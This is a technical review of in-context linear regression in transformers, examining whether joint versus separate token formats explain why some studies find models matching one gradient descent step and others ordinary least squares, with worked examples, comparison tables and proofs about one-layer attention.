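# Whether token format explains why in-context regression transformers appear to match gradient descent in some studies and least squares in others

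## The regression task, the candidate algorithms and the two token formats

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of vectors, called tokens, updates them layer by layer, and produces a prediction from their final version. Large language models are transformers, and they can do in-context learning. Given a few worked examples of a new task in the input, a model can often handle the next case correctly, although its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, stresses that only the model's internal activations change from one task to the next.

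In-context regression is a task in which a model predicts the label of a query input from example pairs (x, y) in the same prompt, with its weights fixed. For linear regression, textbooks give several procedures, each with a formula, so researchers can check a small transformer's predictions against all of them. With real text, it is hard to tell what procedure a model has learned, because nobody can write down the right one for comparison.

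In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) found models that match gradient descent. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found that their deepest models match ordinary least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues put each input and its label into one token in most of their experiments, while Akyürek and colleagues put them into separate tokens. This difference in format is an obvious possible explanation for the different results, but the studies also differ in attention, depth and training loss, which could explain them too.

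### The task

The standard form of the task comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). For each prompt, the experimenter randomly draws a weight vector w and inputs x₁, …, xₙ, then computes a label yᵢ = w·xᵢ for each input. The dot denotes the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Some studies add random noise to the labels. The prompt contains the input-label pairs and one further input, the query x, but not w. The correct output is w·x, and training penalises the squared error. Training uses millions of prompts, each with a new w.

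Because w changes with each prompt, a model cannot do well by storing one answer in its weights. It could in principle store many, but Garg and colleagues ruled that out for their model. Their training run used 32 million values of w, and even the best of those would have left an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt. With 40 examples of 20-dimensional inputs, the trained model's error was below 0.001.

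As a two-dimensional example, let the hidden w be (1, 1) and the inputs be x₁ = (2, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1), so the labels are 2 and 1. For the query (1, 1), the correct answer is 2.

### Three ways to fit the examples

X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and y is the list of labels. All three candidate algorithms start from the sum Xᵀy = Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is (4, 1) in the example. They differ in how they use XᵀX, which measures how far the inputs spread in each direction. Here it has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

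Ordinary least squares (OLS) takes the weights that minimise the squared error on the examples. If XᵀX has an inverse, they are

OLS weights = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

In the example, OLS divides 4 by 4 and 1 by 1 and recovers (1, 1) exactly. With too few examples, many weight vectors fit equally well, and OLS by convention takes the shortest. For instance, given only the pair (2, 0) and 2, any vector (1, b) fits, so OLS takes (1, 0) and its prediction for the query falls to 1.

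Gradient descent (GD) approaches the same minimum in steps. For the loss ‖Xw − y‖²/(2n) and a learning rate η, one step replaces w by w − (η/n)Xᵀ(Xw − y). Starting from w = 0, most of this disappears:

weights after one GD step = (η/n)Xᵀy = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

The step doesn't invert a matrix or use XᵀX. With η = 1/2 and two examples, the total step size η/n is 1/4, and the step gives (1, 0.25). The first weight is right, but the second is far too small because the examples spread twice as far in the first direction, so the loss has four times the curvature there. A total step size of 1 would correct the second weight but raise the first to 4. Further steps of size 1/4 slowly close the gap, with the second weight rising from 0.25 to 0.44 and then 0.58. Von Oswald and colleagues describe a variant, GD++, that also transforms the inputs at each step, which evens out the curvature.

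Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights:

ridge weights = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. A penalty of 1 turns the divisors 4 and 1 into 5 and 2, and the weights become (0.8, 0.5). The weight with less evidence behind it shrinks more.

| Method | Weights | Prediction for (1, 1) | for (1, 0) | for (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 9 |
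| One GD step, total size 1/4 | (1, 0.25) | 1.25 | 1 | 6 |
| Ridge, penalty 1 | (0.8, 0.5) | 1.3 | 0.8 | 6 |

### Why ridge is the best predictor on noisy data

Training favours a low average squared error over prompts, and the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the label given everything in the prompt. That mean has a simple formula if the experimenter draws w from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ² in each direction, and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the labels. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of a weight vector given the examples is then, up to a constant,

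−‖Xw − y‖²/(2σ²) − ‖w‖²/(2τ²).

Multiplying this by −2σ² gives the quantity that ridge regression minimises, with λ = σ²/τ². The distribution over w is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean, and the ridge weights are that mean. Ridge with this penalty is therefore the Bayes-optimal predictor, meaning that no method has a lower expected error on such prompts. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the derivation for a Gaussian prior with any mean and covariance, where the penalty can differ by direction.

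The appropriate ridge penalty λ increases with the noise in the labels and decreases as the prior over the weights widens. Akyürek and colleagues point out that as the noise goes to zero, λ does too, and ridge becomes OLS. The labels in the worked example contain no noise, so OLS is the right method there. A penalty of 1 would be appropriate if the noise variance equalled the prior variance of the weights.

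All this assumes a fresh w for every prompt. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that if training recycles a fixed list of weight vectors, the best prediction on the training prompts comes from an average over the list, weighted towards the vectors that better fit the examples. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, treat this average as the memorising solution and ridge as the one that generalises to new tasks.

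A model with enough capacity and training should end up close to the optimal predictor, which is ridge, or OLS if the labels are noiseless, regardless of how it computes its predictions. A match with a single GD step needs more explanation, because one step is usually not the best available predictor. Something must have kept the model from doing better, and one possible cause is the way the prompt presents the data.

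### Two ways to write the prompt

A transformer needs tokens of equal length, but an input has d entries and a label only one. Joint tokens solve this by gluing the two together. Each example becomes one token (x, y) and the query becomes (x, 0), with the zero marking the place of the missing label. The worked example takes three tokens:

(2, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0).

Separate tokens alternate inputs and labels, with zeros filling the unused entries, and the same prompt takes five:

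(2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0).

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) uses both formats and calls them Concat and Interleave. The separate format varies between papers. Akyürek and colleagues put the label's entry first, which makes no substantive difference. Garg and colleagues pad the label only to the length of the input, without reserving an entry for it, so the input (2, 0) and its label 2 both become (2, 0) and can be told apart only by their places in the sequence.

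With separate tokens, the model needs position information in any case. Swapping the labels, so that (2, 0) goes with 1 and (0, 1) goes with 2, leaves the same five vectors in the prompt but changes the OLS weights to (0.5, 2) and the prediction for the query from 2 to 2.5. A model without information about order would have to give both prompts the same answer. Joint tokens avoid this problem because each token contains both an input and its label, and the order of the examples doesn't affect the regression.

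### Attention, linear attention and the causal mask

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define its output as a weighted sum of vectors. Multiplication by learned matrices gives each token a request, a key and a value. (The usual word for the request is "query", which invites confusion with the regression query.) The layer compares one token's request with every token's key by inner product, converts the scores into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In matrix form this is

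softmax(QKᵀ/√m)V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the requests, keys and values, and m is the length of a key. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. A standard transformer adds the result to the token and then applies a small feed-forward network to each token on its own.

Linear attention leaves out the softmax. In the compact notation of *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024), with the letters changed, a layer adds to token eᵢ the sum

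Σⱼ (eⱼᵀA eᵢ) B eⱼ,

where A and B are learned matrices. Everything in it is a product of token entries.

The joint tokens of the worked example show how softmax and linear attention differ. Suppose A compares only the inputs, so that the two examples score 2 and 1 against the query, and B picks out the labels, which are also 2 and 1. Softmax attention over the two examples, ignoring scaling, gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and returns an average label of 1.73. Linear attention multiplies each score by its label and adds the products: 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. With a factor of 1/4 inside B, the output is 1.25, which is the prediction of one GD step. They match because the one-step prediction for a query x is (η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), a sum of labels weighted by inner products.

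When the same two matrices are applied to separate tokens, every term is zero because no token contains both an input and its label. The model first needs a pairing step, a computation that brings each x and its y into one position. It also needs a way to tell which label follows which input. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, note that if every token can attend to every other, separate tokens require position encodings, extra numbers that mark a token's place in the sequence.

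Many transformers have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. With separate tokens for inputs and labels, the model has access to x₁, y₁ and x₂ at the position of x₂, but not to y₂. The experimenter can therefore ask for a prediction at every input, and Garg and colleagues train on the average error over all of them. A joint token contains its own label, which a prediction at that position could copy, so von Oswald and colleagues train on the query's error alone. A study that switches formats is likely to switch mask and loss as well, which makes the effect of the format hard to isolate.

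### Matching outputs and matching steps

"The model matches OLS" can mean that its predictions agree with those of OLS, or that its layers carry out a particular computation of the OLS solution. Akyürek and colleagues call these the computational and algorithmic levels, terms they borrow from the neuroscientist David Marr. The distinction matters for OLS because OLS defines a solution without specifying how to compute it. Repeated gradient descent approaches that solution. In the worked example, its prediction for the query rises from 1.25 after one step to 1.99 after sixteen. Iterative Newton, which repeatedly improves an estimate of a matrix inverse, approaches the same solution. A deep model could therefore match OLS in every output while running only gradient descent.

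Matching predictions on a few queries can overstate how similar two algorithms are. In the table above, one GD step and OLS give the same prediction for (1, 0), and one GD step and ridge give the same prediction for (5, 4), though no two rows have the same weights. Akyürek and colleagues therefore use two measures. The first is the average squared difference between predictions over many prompts and queries. For the second, they hold a prompt fixed, fit a linear model to the transformer's predictions on many queries, and compare the fitted weights, called the induced weights, with those of each algorithm.

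The choice of prompts also affects how easily the candidate algorithms can be told apart. If the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), XᵀX is the identity matrix and one GD step of total size 1 gives the OLS weights exactly. Long prompts of independent standard Gaussian inputs come close to this case, because XᵀX/n approaches the identity as n grows. Short prompts and unevenly spread inputs separate the candidates much better.

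Determining which steps a model takes requires evidence beyond ordinary test predictions. After showing close agreement in outputs, von Oswald and colleagues warn that "the underlying algorithms could still be different". They then compare the trained weights with weights built by hand to perform a GD step, change the range of the inputs, and apply the trained layer several times. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) treats a model's layers as the successive steps of an algorithm and extracts a prediction after each. How much such tests can establish depends on the model. In a single layer of linear attention, the learned matrices are the whole computation, so comparing them with the hand-built ones nearly settles which algorithm the layer uses. No comparison that direct is available for a twelve-layer model with softmax and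 feed-forward networks.

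## The conflicting reports and the settings behind them

The conflicting results come from three papers. Garg et al. and Akyürek et al. used deep models, put each input and its label in separate tokens, and found predictions close to ordinary least squares. Von Oswald et al. used a single layer, put each input and its label together in one token, and found that predictions almost exactly matched one step of gradient descent. All three papers drew each weight vector from a standard Gaussian.

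### Deep models that predict like least squares

Garg and colleagues' main model uses the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers, 8 attention heads and about 9.5 million parameters. The inputs have 20 dimensions, and the labels contain no noise. Error is measured as the squared error divided by 20, so a model that always predicts zero scores 1. After 20 examples, ordinary least squares has an error of 0 and the transformer has an error of 0.02. The transformer's error falls to 0.0006 after 40 examples.

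With fewer than 20 examples, OLS recovers only the part of w that lies in the directions the example inputs cover. Garg and colleagues tested whether the transformer does the same by computing how its prediction changes with the query, which for a linear predictor gives the weight vector. The result pointed almost exactly along the part of w that OLS would recover, so the transformer also resembles OLS on short prompts.

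Their comparison included an "averaging" estimator with the weights (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, which did far worse than the transformer. Garg and colleagues don't describe it as gradient descent, but the formula is that of one GD step from zero with a learning rate of 1. They didn't tune that rate, so a better step might have come closer to the transformer. A short calculation shows how much closer. Without noise, one step gives the weights (η/n)XᵀXw. For standard Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, XᵀX averages nI and its square averages n(n + d + 1)I, so the expected error on the same scale is

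1 − 2η + η²(n + d + 1)/n.

A single GD step with the best learning rate, n/(n + d + 1), leaves an error of (d + 1)/(n + d + 1). For n = 40 examples in d = 20 dimensions, that error is 0.34, more than 500 times the transformer's, so this transformer isn't computing a single GD step.

Akyürek and colleagues searched over depth, width and number of heads, and kept the combination with the lowest validation loss, which had 16 layers, a width of 512 and 4 heads. Choosing by loss slightly favours OLS, since OLS has the lowest possible error on noiseless data. The prompts contained 40 pairs in 8 dimensions. For almost any number of examples, the squared difference between the model and OLS, adjusted for dimension, was below 0.01. The model's induced weights matched those of OLS equally well. Nearest-neighbour methods, one GD step and one pass of stochastic gradient descent (which updates the weights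 after each example) all matched the model less closely. The formula above implies that even the best single GD step would differ from OLS by about 0.18 at the end of the prompt.

The algorithms compared do not include gradient descent run for many steps. That procedure approaches OLS, so the comparison can rule out a single step of gradient descent but not a run of fifty steps.

Akyürek and colleagues then added noise to the labels and varied both its variance and the variance of the weights. At every setting, the ridge penalty that best fitted the model was the Bayes-optimal one. This is more informative than the noiseless match, because a model that had learned only OLS would have failed here. It supports the expectation that a large enough model ends up near the best predictor for its training data. According to an appendix, however, when there are fewer examples than dimensions, the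 model's predictions aren't quite a linear function of the query, whereas OLS and ridge predictions always are. The induced weights then describe only the nearest linear predictor.

### A single layer that predicts like one gradient step

The central experiment of von Oswald and colleagues uses one layer of linear attention with one head and no feed-forward network. Each prompt has 10 examples in 10 dimensions, with input entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and noiseless labels. They compare this layer with one GD step from zero, using the learning rate that works best over 10,000 tasks.

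The trained layer and the gradient descent step had the same loss. On 10,000 validation tasks, their predictions were nearly identical, and so were the derivatives of those predictions with respect to the query. In this model, that derivative is the induced weight vector, so the two methods fitted nearly the same linear function to each prompt.

Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the layer's trained weights with weights they had built by hand to carry out a GD step. The layer has four learned matrices, but only two products of them affect the output, and multiplying one product by a constant while dividing the other by it doesn't change the output. Once they had corrected for this scale, the trained products matched the hand-built ones. A layer with the average of the trained and hand-built products had the same loss as a layer with either set.

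They didn't include OLS in their comparison, though it would answer every query exactly from 10 noiseless examples in 10 dimensions. Repeating the calculation above for uniform inputs shows that the best single GD step has about half the error of always answering zero. The trained layer therefore predicts poorly compared with the deep models, so the reports must be describing different behaviours.

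### The settings side by side

| Study | Format | Attention | Feed-forward networks | Layers | Causal mask | Training loss on | Pairs and dimensions | Label noise in training | Compared with | Reported match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Separate | Softmax | Yes | 12 | Yes | Every prefix | Up to 41 pairs, 20 dimensions | None | OLS, nearest neighbours, averaging | Error comparable to OLS |
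| Akyürek and colleagues, main model | Separate | Softmax | Yes | 16 | Yes | Every prefix | 40 pairs, 8 dimensions | None, then Gaussian | OLS, ridge, one GD step, one stochastic pass, nearest neighbours | OLS without noise, ridge with noise |
| Von Oswald and colleagues, single layer | Joint | Linear | No | 1 | No | Query only | 10 pairs, 10 dimensions | None | One tuned GD step | One GD step |

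Token format lines up with the reported match, but so do attention, feed-forward networks, depth, mask and training loss. If each of these six settings has two values, there are 64 possible combinations, and the three papers cover two of them. Any one of the six, or any group of them, would fit the results equally well. The two separate-token studies agree on all six (counting 12 and 16 layers both as deep), so comparing them doesn't help separate the settings. It shows only that the match to OLS remains close when the number of dimensions changes from 20 to 8.

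Some differences don't appear in the table. The deep models received Gaussian inputs, while the single-layer model received uniform ones. The deep models also used learned position information and layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector between steps.

The training loss may matter more than it seems to. Carroll and colleagues score their own models on every prefix because many regression algorithms agree once the prompt is long enough, so early predictions are more informative about what a model is doing. Scoring every prefix would also make a fixed gradient descent step work less well, even if format and depth stayed the same. In the Gaussian case, the best total step size η/n is 1/(n + d + 1), which shrinks as examples accumulate. A layer that always sees 10 examples can learn one step size, but a model scored on every prefix needs a different one at each length.

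The settings vary together because the papers had different aims. Von Oswald and colleagues wanted a model simple enough to compare with a formula, whereas Garg and colleagues wanted one close to real language models. Anwar and colleagues use both kinds, with single-layer linear models for theory and GPT-2-style models for experiments. According to Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, the claim that transformers learn optimisation algorithms rests on the observations that simplified models can implement such algorithms exactly and that standard models learn solutions with similar properties. They say it is still unclear whether conclusions about the simplified models carry over to the standard ones.

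### Three readings of the disagreement

Token format could be the deciding factor. With joint tokens, the first attention layer can carry out a GD step, whereas with separate tokens the model must do the pairing step first. With separate tokens and a causal mask, it might be easier for a model to update a running solution after each example than to process all the examples at once. Akyürek and colleagues' hand-built constructions for separate tokens do process one example at a time. Training could therefore lead to different algorithms simply because each format makes different ones easier to learn.

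This explanation for the conflicting reports comes from comparing the papers, and none of them proposes it. Von Oswald and colleagues argue nearly the opposite. They present a separate-token experiment as evidence that a transformer first converts its tokens into the joint format and then runs gradient descent. Dong and colleagues reach a similar view from theory. In their analysis of linear transformers on separate tokens, a model with L layers uses one layer to pair the tokens and the other L − 1 for a variant of gradient descent. In that case, the separate format uses up one layer, which is serious for a model with one or two layers and trivial for a model with sixteen.

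One reading is that depth and architecture decide which algorithm a model appears to match, and that token format matters little. On this view, a model comes as close to the best predictor as its structure allows. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that a gradient descent step is the best update available to a single linear attention layer. A deep softmax model can implement a much better predictor and ends up near OLS or ridge regression. The reports would then be compatible, because each group found what its model would be expected to learn.

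Akyürek and colleagues come closest to stating this view. Based on a depth sweep that kept separate tokens throughout, they report that the best-matching algorithm changes with depth and noise. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* likewise warns that deeper models "can behave differently from single-layer models". Liu and colleagues list the architectural differences between the theory and standard practice: softmax in place of linear attention, a causal mask, feed-forward networks and layer normalisation. Their list doesn't include token format, but it shows a weakness of this view, which bundles several factors together. If depth is the real cause, the kind of attention might be irrelevant, or the reverse.

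The named algorithms may also be the wrong descriptions, for example because trained transformers run some other known method. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* argues for a procedure much like Iterative Newton, which approaches OLS far faster than gradient descent does. The newer *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) calls the experimental evidence for learned gradient descent "still unclear" and describes a small transformer with masked linear attention that learned to use a closed-form least-squares solution. That shouldn't happen if linear attention is enough to produce gradient descent. But the training target was the least-squares estimate itself, so training rewarded OLS directly. The paper also notes that a model this small may have too few layers for enough gradient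 descent steps, and that gradient descent may become effective in larger models.

The more radical version is that the models run no textbook algorithm. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, conclude that OLS, gradient descent and similar rules cannot explain how these transformers generalise. Their main evidence comes from inputs unlike those in training, but they also report that on familiar inputs the model's error levels off orders of magnitude above that of OLS. Liu and colleagues also found limited precision when they trained transformers of up to 64 layers on problems with 20 examples in 5 dimensions. Going from 32 to 64 layers brought very little improvement, and the deepest models stalled at a squared error of about 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent keeps improving until it reaches the limits of the computer's arithmetic, at an error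 nearly a million times smaller.

This plateau rules out an exact implementation of gradient descent across all 64 layers, but the earlier layers may still approximate it. Once the error is tiny, training does little to reduce it further, so the later layers may stop following the algorithm.

Unlike the other two readings, this one can explain why papers with nearly the same token format and architecture reach different conclusions. Hill and colleagues closely follow the setup of Garg and colleagues: a GPT-2-style model, separate tokens, 20 dimensions and 40 examples. The paper that argues for Newton's method also adopts Garg's model and format. Yet one paper reports performance comparable to OLS, another a Newton-like method, and another no standard method. The papers differ in what they measure and in how close a match they require, so some of the disagreement is about what counts as a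 match. For example, an error of 0.0006 where OLS has none is small compared with an error of 1 but very large compared with a computer's rounding error.

### What changing one factor would show

The readings lead to different expectations for experiments that none of the three original papers' main comparisons contains.

| Change | If format decides | If depth and architecture decide | If the named algorithms are wrong |
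|---|---|---|---|
| Give a deep softmax model joint instead of separate tokens | It moves away from OLS, towards gradient descent | It stays close to OLS | It stays roughly as close to OLS as before, with the same limits on precision |
| Give a linear model separate tokens and one extra layer for pairing | It no longer matches a GD step | It matches one GD step again | It may match in output, but its internal steps differ |
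| Add linear layers while keeping joint tokens | It matches as many GD steps as it has layers | It approaches OLS as fast as its structure allows | It approaches OLS along a path that plain gradient descent doesn't follow |

The second row has to add a layer as well as change the token format, because a single linear layer can't do the regression from separate tokens and would fail whichever explanation is right. The extra layer makes the comparison fair, but it also changes the depth.

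The first row is the most direct test of the format explanation, though a strong version of that explanation already looks unlikely. A 12-layer model that matched one GD step would have an error hundreds of times larger than the one Garg and colleagues measured, and training would tend to reduce that error. In a more plausible version, both formats would lead a deep model to nearly the same predictions, but each layer would act like a step of gradient descent only if the tokens were joint. Testing this version requires measurements from inside the network, not just comparisons of outputs.

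A fair test of the first row also has to hold the mask and the loss fixed. Both formats can keep the causal mask if the query comes last, since the query can then attend to every example. Both can compute the loss on the query alone, with the number of examples varying from prompt to prompt so that the model still has to handle short ones. The two remaining differences would be that the separate format needs nearly twice as many tokens for the same examples and needs position information to match each input with its output.

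## Proofs of what one attention layer can compute in each format

A single layer of linear attention is simple enough that proofs can establish the best prediction it could make in each token format without training it. With joint tokens, the best it can do is one step of gradient descent, while with separate tokens it can do no better than always predicting zero. It can't match ordinary least squares in either format.

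### One layer on joint tokens can take a gradient descent step

Von Oswald and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 1 by writing down suitable weights. The key and request matrices keep the input part of a token and erase its label, so example i scores xᵢ·x against the query. The value matrix keeps only the label and reverses its sign. A last matrix multiplies everything by η/n. The attention sum then changes the query's label entry from 0 to

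−(η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

Reversing the sign gives the prediction of one GD step from zero, so the layer and the step agree exactly on every prompt.

The layer updates the examples in the same way as the query. If w₁ is the weight vector after the step, each label yᵢ becomes its residual, yᵢ − w₁·xᵢ. With a total step size of 1/4, the two-dimensional example from earlier has w₁ = (1, 0.25), so its labels 2 and 1 become 0 and 0.75. A second layer with the same weights takes a GD step on these residuals, which raises the prediction from 1.25 to 1.44, the same result as a second step of ordinary gradient descent. A stack of K layers can therefore take K steps if every example can attend to all the others and the query is excluded from the keys and values.

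### Why no single linear layer does better

Explicit weights show only that the layer can take a GD step. To show that training would favour one, the proofs rely on a symmetry that can be stated in a few lines.

Whatever matrices the layer has, its prediction is a sum over the examples of a score times a value. Both are weighted sums of the entries of (xᵢ, yᵢ). Multiplying them out gives products of two input entries, products of an input entry with the label, and the label squared. Now swap w for −w and keep the inputs. Every label changes sign, and so does the correct answer t = w·x. The products of an input entry with the label also change sign, while the other terms stay as they were. Write the prediction as s + f, where s is the part that stays and f the part that flips. The squared error, averaged over w and −w, is

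s² + (f − t)².

A Gaussian prior centred on zero makes w and −w equally likely, so the part s can only add to the error, and the best layer sets it to zero. The remaining terms combine into x·(C Σ yᵢxᵢ), where C is a matrix fixed by training and the same for every prompt. This is one GD step from zero with C as a preconditioner, which can make the step longer in some directions than in others. If the inputs are standard Gaussian, all directions are alike, so the best C is a multiple of the identity and the step is plain GD. Extra heads don't help, because a sum of such expressions has the same form.

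*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali et al., 2024) uses this symmetry to prove the result for standard Gaussian inputs and weights with Gaussian label noise. An intermediate step of the proof shows that, up to a constant, the training loss equals the average squared distance between the layer's induced weights and the ridge weights. So the training target for this layer is ridge regression, just as it is for a deep transformer. One GD step is the closest the layer can get to that target. The layer can't compute ridge exactly because that requires the inverse of XᵀX + σ²I, where σ² is the noise variance, and one layer of linear attention can form only linear and quadratic functions of the inputs.

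They also replace the linear target with nonlinear ones, such as a neural network with random weights. The best layer still takes one GD step on a linear regression problem. The step therefore comes from the layer's limits and the input distribution, and depends little on whether the target is linear.

For unevenly spread inputs, the optimal preconditioner has an explicit formula, due to Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. They assume noiseless labels, standard Gaussian weights, and Gaussian inputs with any covariance. In a direction where the inputs have variance λᵢ, the best total step size is

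1/((n + 1)λᵢ + Σλₖ),

where the sum runs over all directions. Take 40 examples in two dimensions, with input variances of 4 and 1. The step sizes are 1/169 and 1/46, whereas the average diagonal entries of XᵀX are 160 and 40. On average, then, the layer recovers 95% of the first weight and 87% of the second. With more examples both figures approach 100%, because C approaches the inverse of the average XᵀX. OLS, by contrast, uses the inverse of the XᵀX in the prompt at hand. A single linear layer can adjust to how inputs are usually spread, but not to how they happen to be spread in one prompt.

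An optimum is informative about trained models only if training finds it. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that training does find it under idealised conditions, with the same data assumptions as Ahn and colleagues. The proof assumes gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the average loss over infinitely many prompts, starting from small enough weights with a particular block structure. Von Oswald and colleagues reached the same kind of solution by training on finite batches with the Adam optimiser, which the theorem doesn't cover.

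All three papers use joint tokens, mostly for convenience. Mahankali and colleagues explain in a footnote that separate tokens would introduce attention scores between one example's input and another's label, which would complicate the analysis. Zhang and colleagues warn that training would behave differently if the prompt were written another way. Their theorems do not cover separate tokens.

### Why one linear layer fails on separate tokens

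A linear attention layer sums one contribution per token, each of which depends only on that token and the query. When inputs and labels are in separate tokens, an input token can contribute products of two input entries, and a label token can contribute the square of its label. The layer can't compute the product yᵢxᵢ, which every GD step needs, because no token contains both yᵢ and xᵢ.

No part of the output changes sign with w, so by the symmetry argument f is zero and the average error is s² + t². The best choice is s = 0, so the layer answers zero to every query. In the small example, w = (1, 1) gives the labels 2 and 1 and the correct answer 2, while w = (−1, −1) gives the labels −2 and −1 and the correct answer −2. The layer has access to the squared labels, 4 and 1, which are the same in both cases.

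Position information doesn't help the layer match inputs to labels, as a slightly longer argument derived here shows. It lets a label token contribute yᵢ itself, weighted by its place in the prompt, and that term changes sign when w does. But the prediction is still the sum of one part computed from the inputs and another computed from the labels, each combined with the query. The inputs alone carry no information about w. The labels alone carry none about its direction, because with inputs spread symmetrically around zero, any list of labels is as likely under −w as under w. Neither part correlates with the correct answer, so the best prediction is still zero.

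Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, prove a related result for a whole class of models. In their prompts, each label belongs to an input at another position, so the model must combine the two. They sum a model's excess error over the Bayes-optimal predictor across T successive predictions. For one layer of linear attention, this total grows in proportion to T, so the average excess error never falls to zero. Widening the layer doesn't change this, and neither does lengthening its context, which lets the layer retain more tokens but not combine them. When each token already contains the matching pair, a wide enough layer can keep the total to the order of √T.

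### The size of the gap

The earlier comparison with Garg and colleagues used a scaled error of (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) for the best single GD step. Multiplying by d gives the expected squared error itself, derived here for standard Gaussian inputs and weights and noiseless labels:

d(d + 1)/(n + d + 1).

The best total step size, 1/(n + d + 1), matches Ahn and colleagues' formula when all variances are 1. The general error formula that Zhang and colleagues prove reduces to the same expression when training and test prompts have equal length.

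The table gives expected squared errors in 20 dimensions, also derived here. The two rows for a linear layer show the lowest error possible with any weights.

| Predictor | 10 examples | 40 examples | 400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer, separate tokens (same as answering zero) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One linear layer, joint tokens (one GD step) | 13.5 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| OLS | 10 | 0 | 0 |

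With 40 examples, a single linear layer has an error of 6.9 on joint tokens and 20 on separate ones, against 0 for OLS. The transformer of Garg and colleagues had an error of about 0.012 on this scale, and one GD step would need roughly 35,000 examples to match it. Moving from joint to separate tokens takes a single linear layer further from OLS, so the change in format can't explain why results shifted from gradient descent to least squares, at least in a model this small. The deep separate-token models must get their accuracy from something else in their architecture.

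Label noise doesn't change this ordering. With noise of variance σ², d + 1 becomes d + 1 + σ² in both places in the formula, so the noise acts like extra dimensions.

Longer prompts at test time help less than one might expect from the table, because the layer's step size is fixed in training. Zhang and colleagues point out that a layer trained on finite prompts keeps some error even when the test prompt is infinitely long. Their layer averages over the examples instead of summing them. If it is trained on prompts of 40 examples in 20 dimensions, it shrinks every regression weight to 40/61 of its true value as the test prompt grows toward infinite length, which leaves an error of 2.4.

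### What softmax changes

The argument about separate tokens depends on each token contributing separately to the output. Softmax breaks that condition because it divides every attention weight by a total over all tokens, both inputs and labels. As a result, the output no longer splits into a part from the inputs and a part from the labels.

*Theoretical Understanding of In-Context Learning in Shallow Transformers with Unstructured Data* (Xing, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that one softmax layer still fails as the number of examples goes to infinity. Each label token adds its label times the exponential of its score to the sum, and the score can depend on the label. With many examples, the sum of these terms and the softmax total both settle near their averages. Those averages depend on the length of w but not on its sign, so the outputs for w and −w become nearly equal and the best prediction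 again approaches zero. This result (Theorem 1) holds with or without a causal mask.

The theorem assumes that the model has no position information or learned token embedding, and that its attention matrix is bounded and has a particular form. The form matters little, because it only drops terms that multiply the query's empty label entry. The theorem also covers only very long prompts, which is a more important restriction. In a short prompt, the softmax total varies with the inputs, which could let a weak signal through, and the theorem doesn't quantify that signal.

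Xing and colleagues also consider one softmax layer with position information but no mask, trained to predict every label in the prompt. The layer can reach a training loss near zero by copying each label from the following token. At test time that label is missing, and more examples don't reduce the error.

### How a second layer solves the problem

If the first layer pairs each input with its label, the second can work as if the tokens had been joint from the start. Von Oswald and colleagues show in their Proposition 3 that one attention head can do this pairing. Each token carries a position code, a vector with a single 1 marking its place. The query matrix shifts the code by one place, so that an input token's query matches only the key of the next token, which holds its label. The head then overwrites the input token's position code with that label, producing (xᵢ, 0, yᵢ). A further head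 can set the leftover label tokens to zero, since they would otherwise interfere.

Proposition 3 covers both linear and softmax attention, but the softmax version needs an adjustment. With the published weights, the matching token scores 1 and all others score 0, so linear attention picks out exactly the matching token. With 40 examples and a query, there are 81 tokens, and softmax would give the matching token a weight of only 0.03. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises that weight above 0.99.

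After pairing, a second linear layer can take a gradient descent step, so two linear layers on separate tokens can reach the error of 6.9 that one layer reaches on joint tokens. The two-layer models that von Oswald and colleagues trained on separate tokens had softmax in the first layer.

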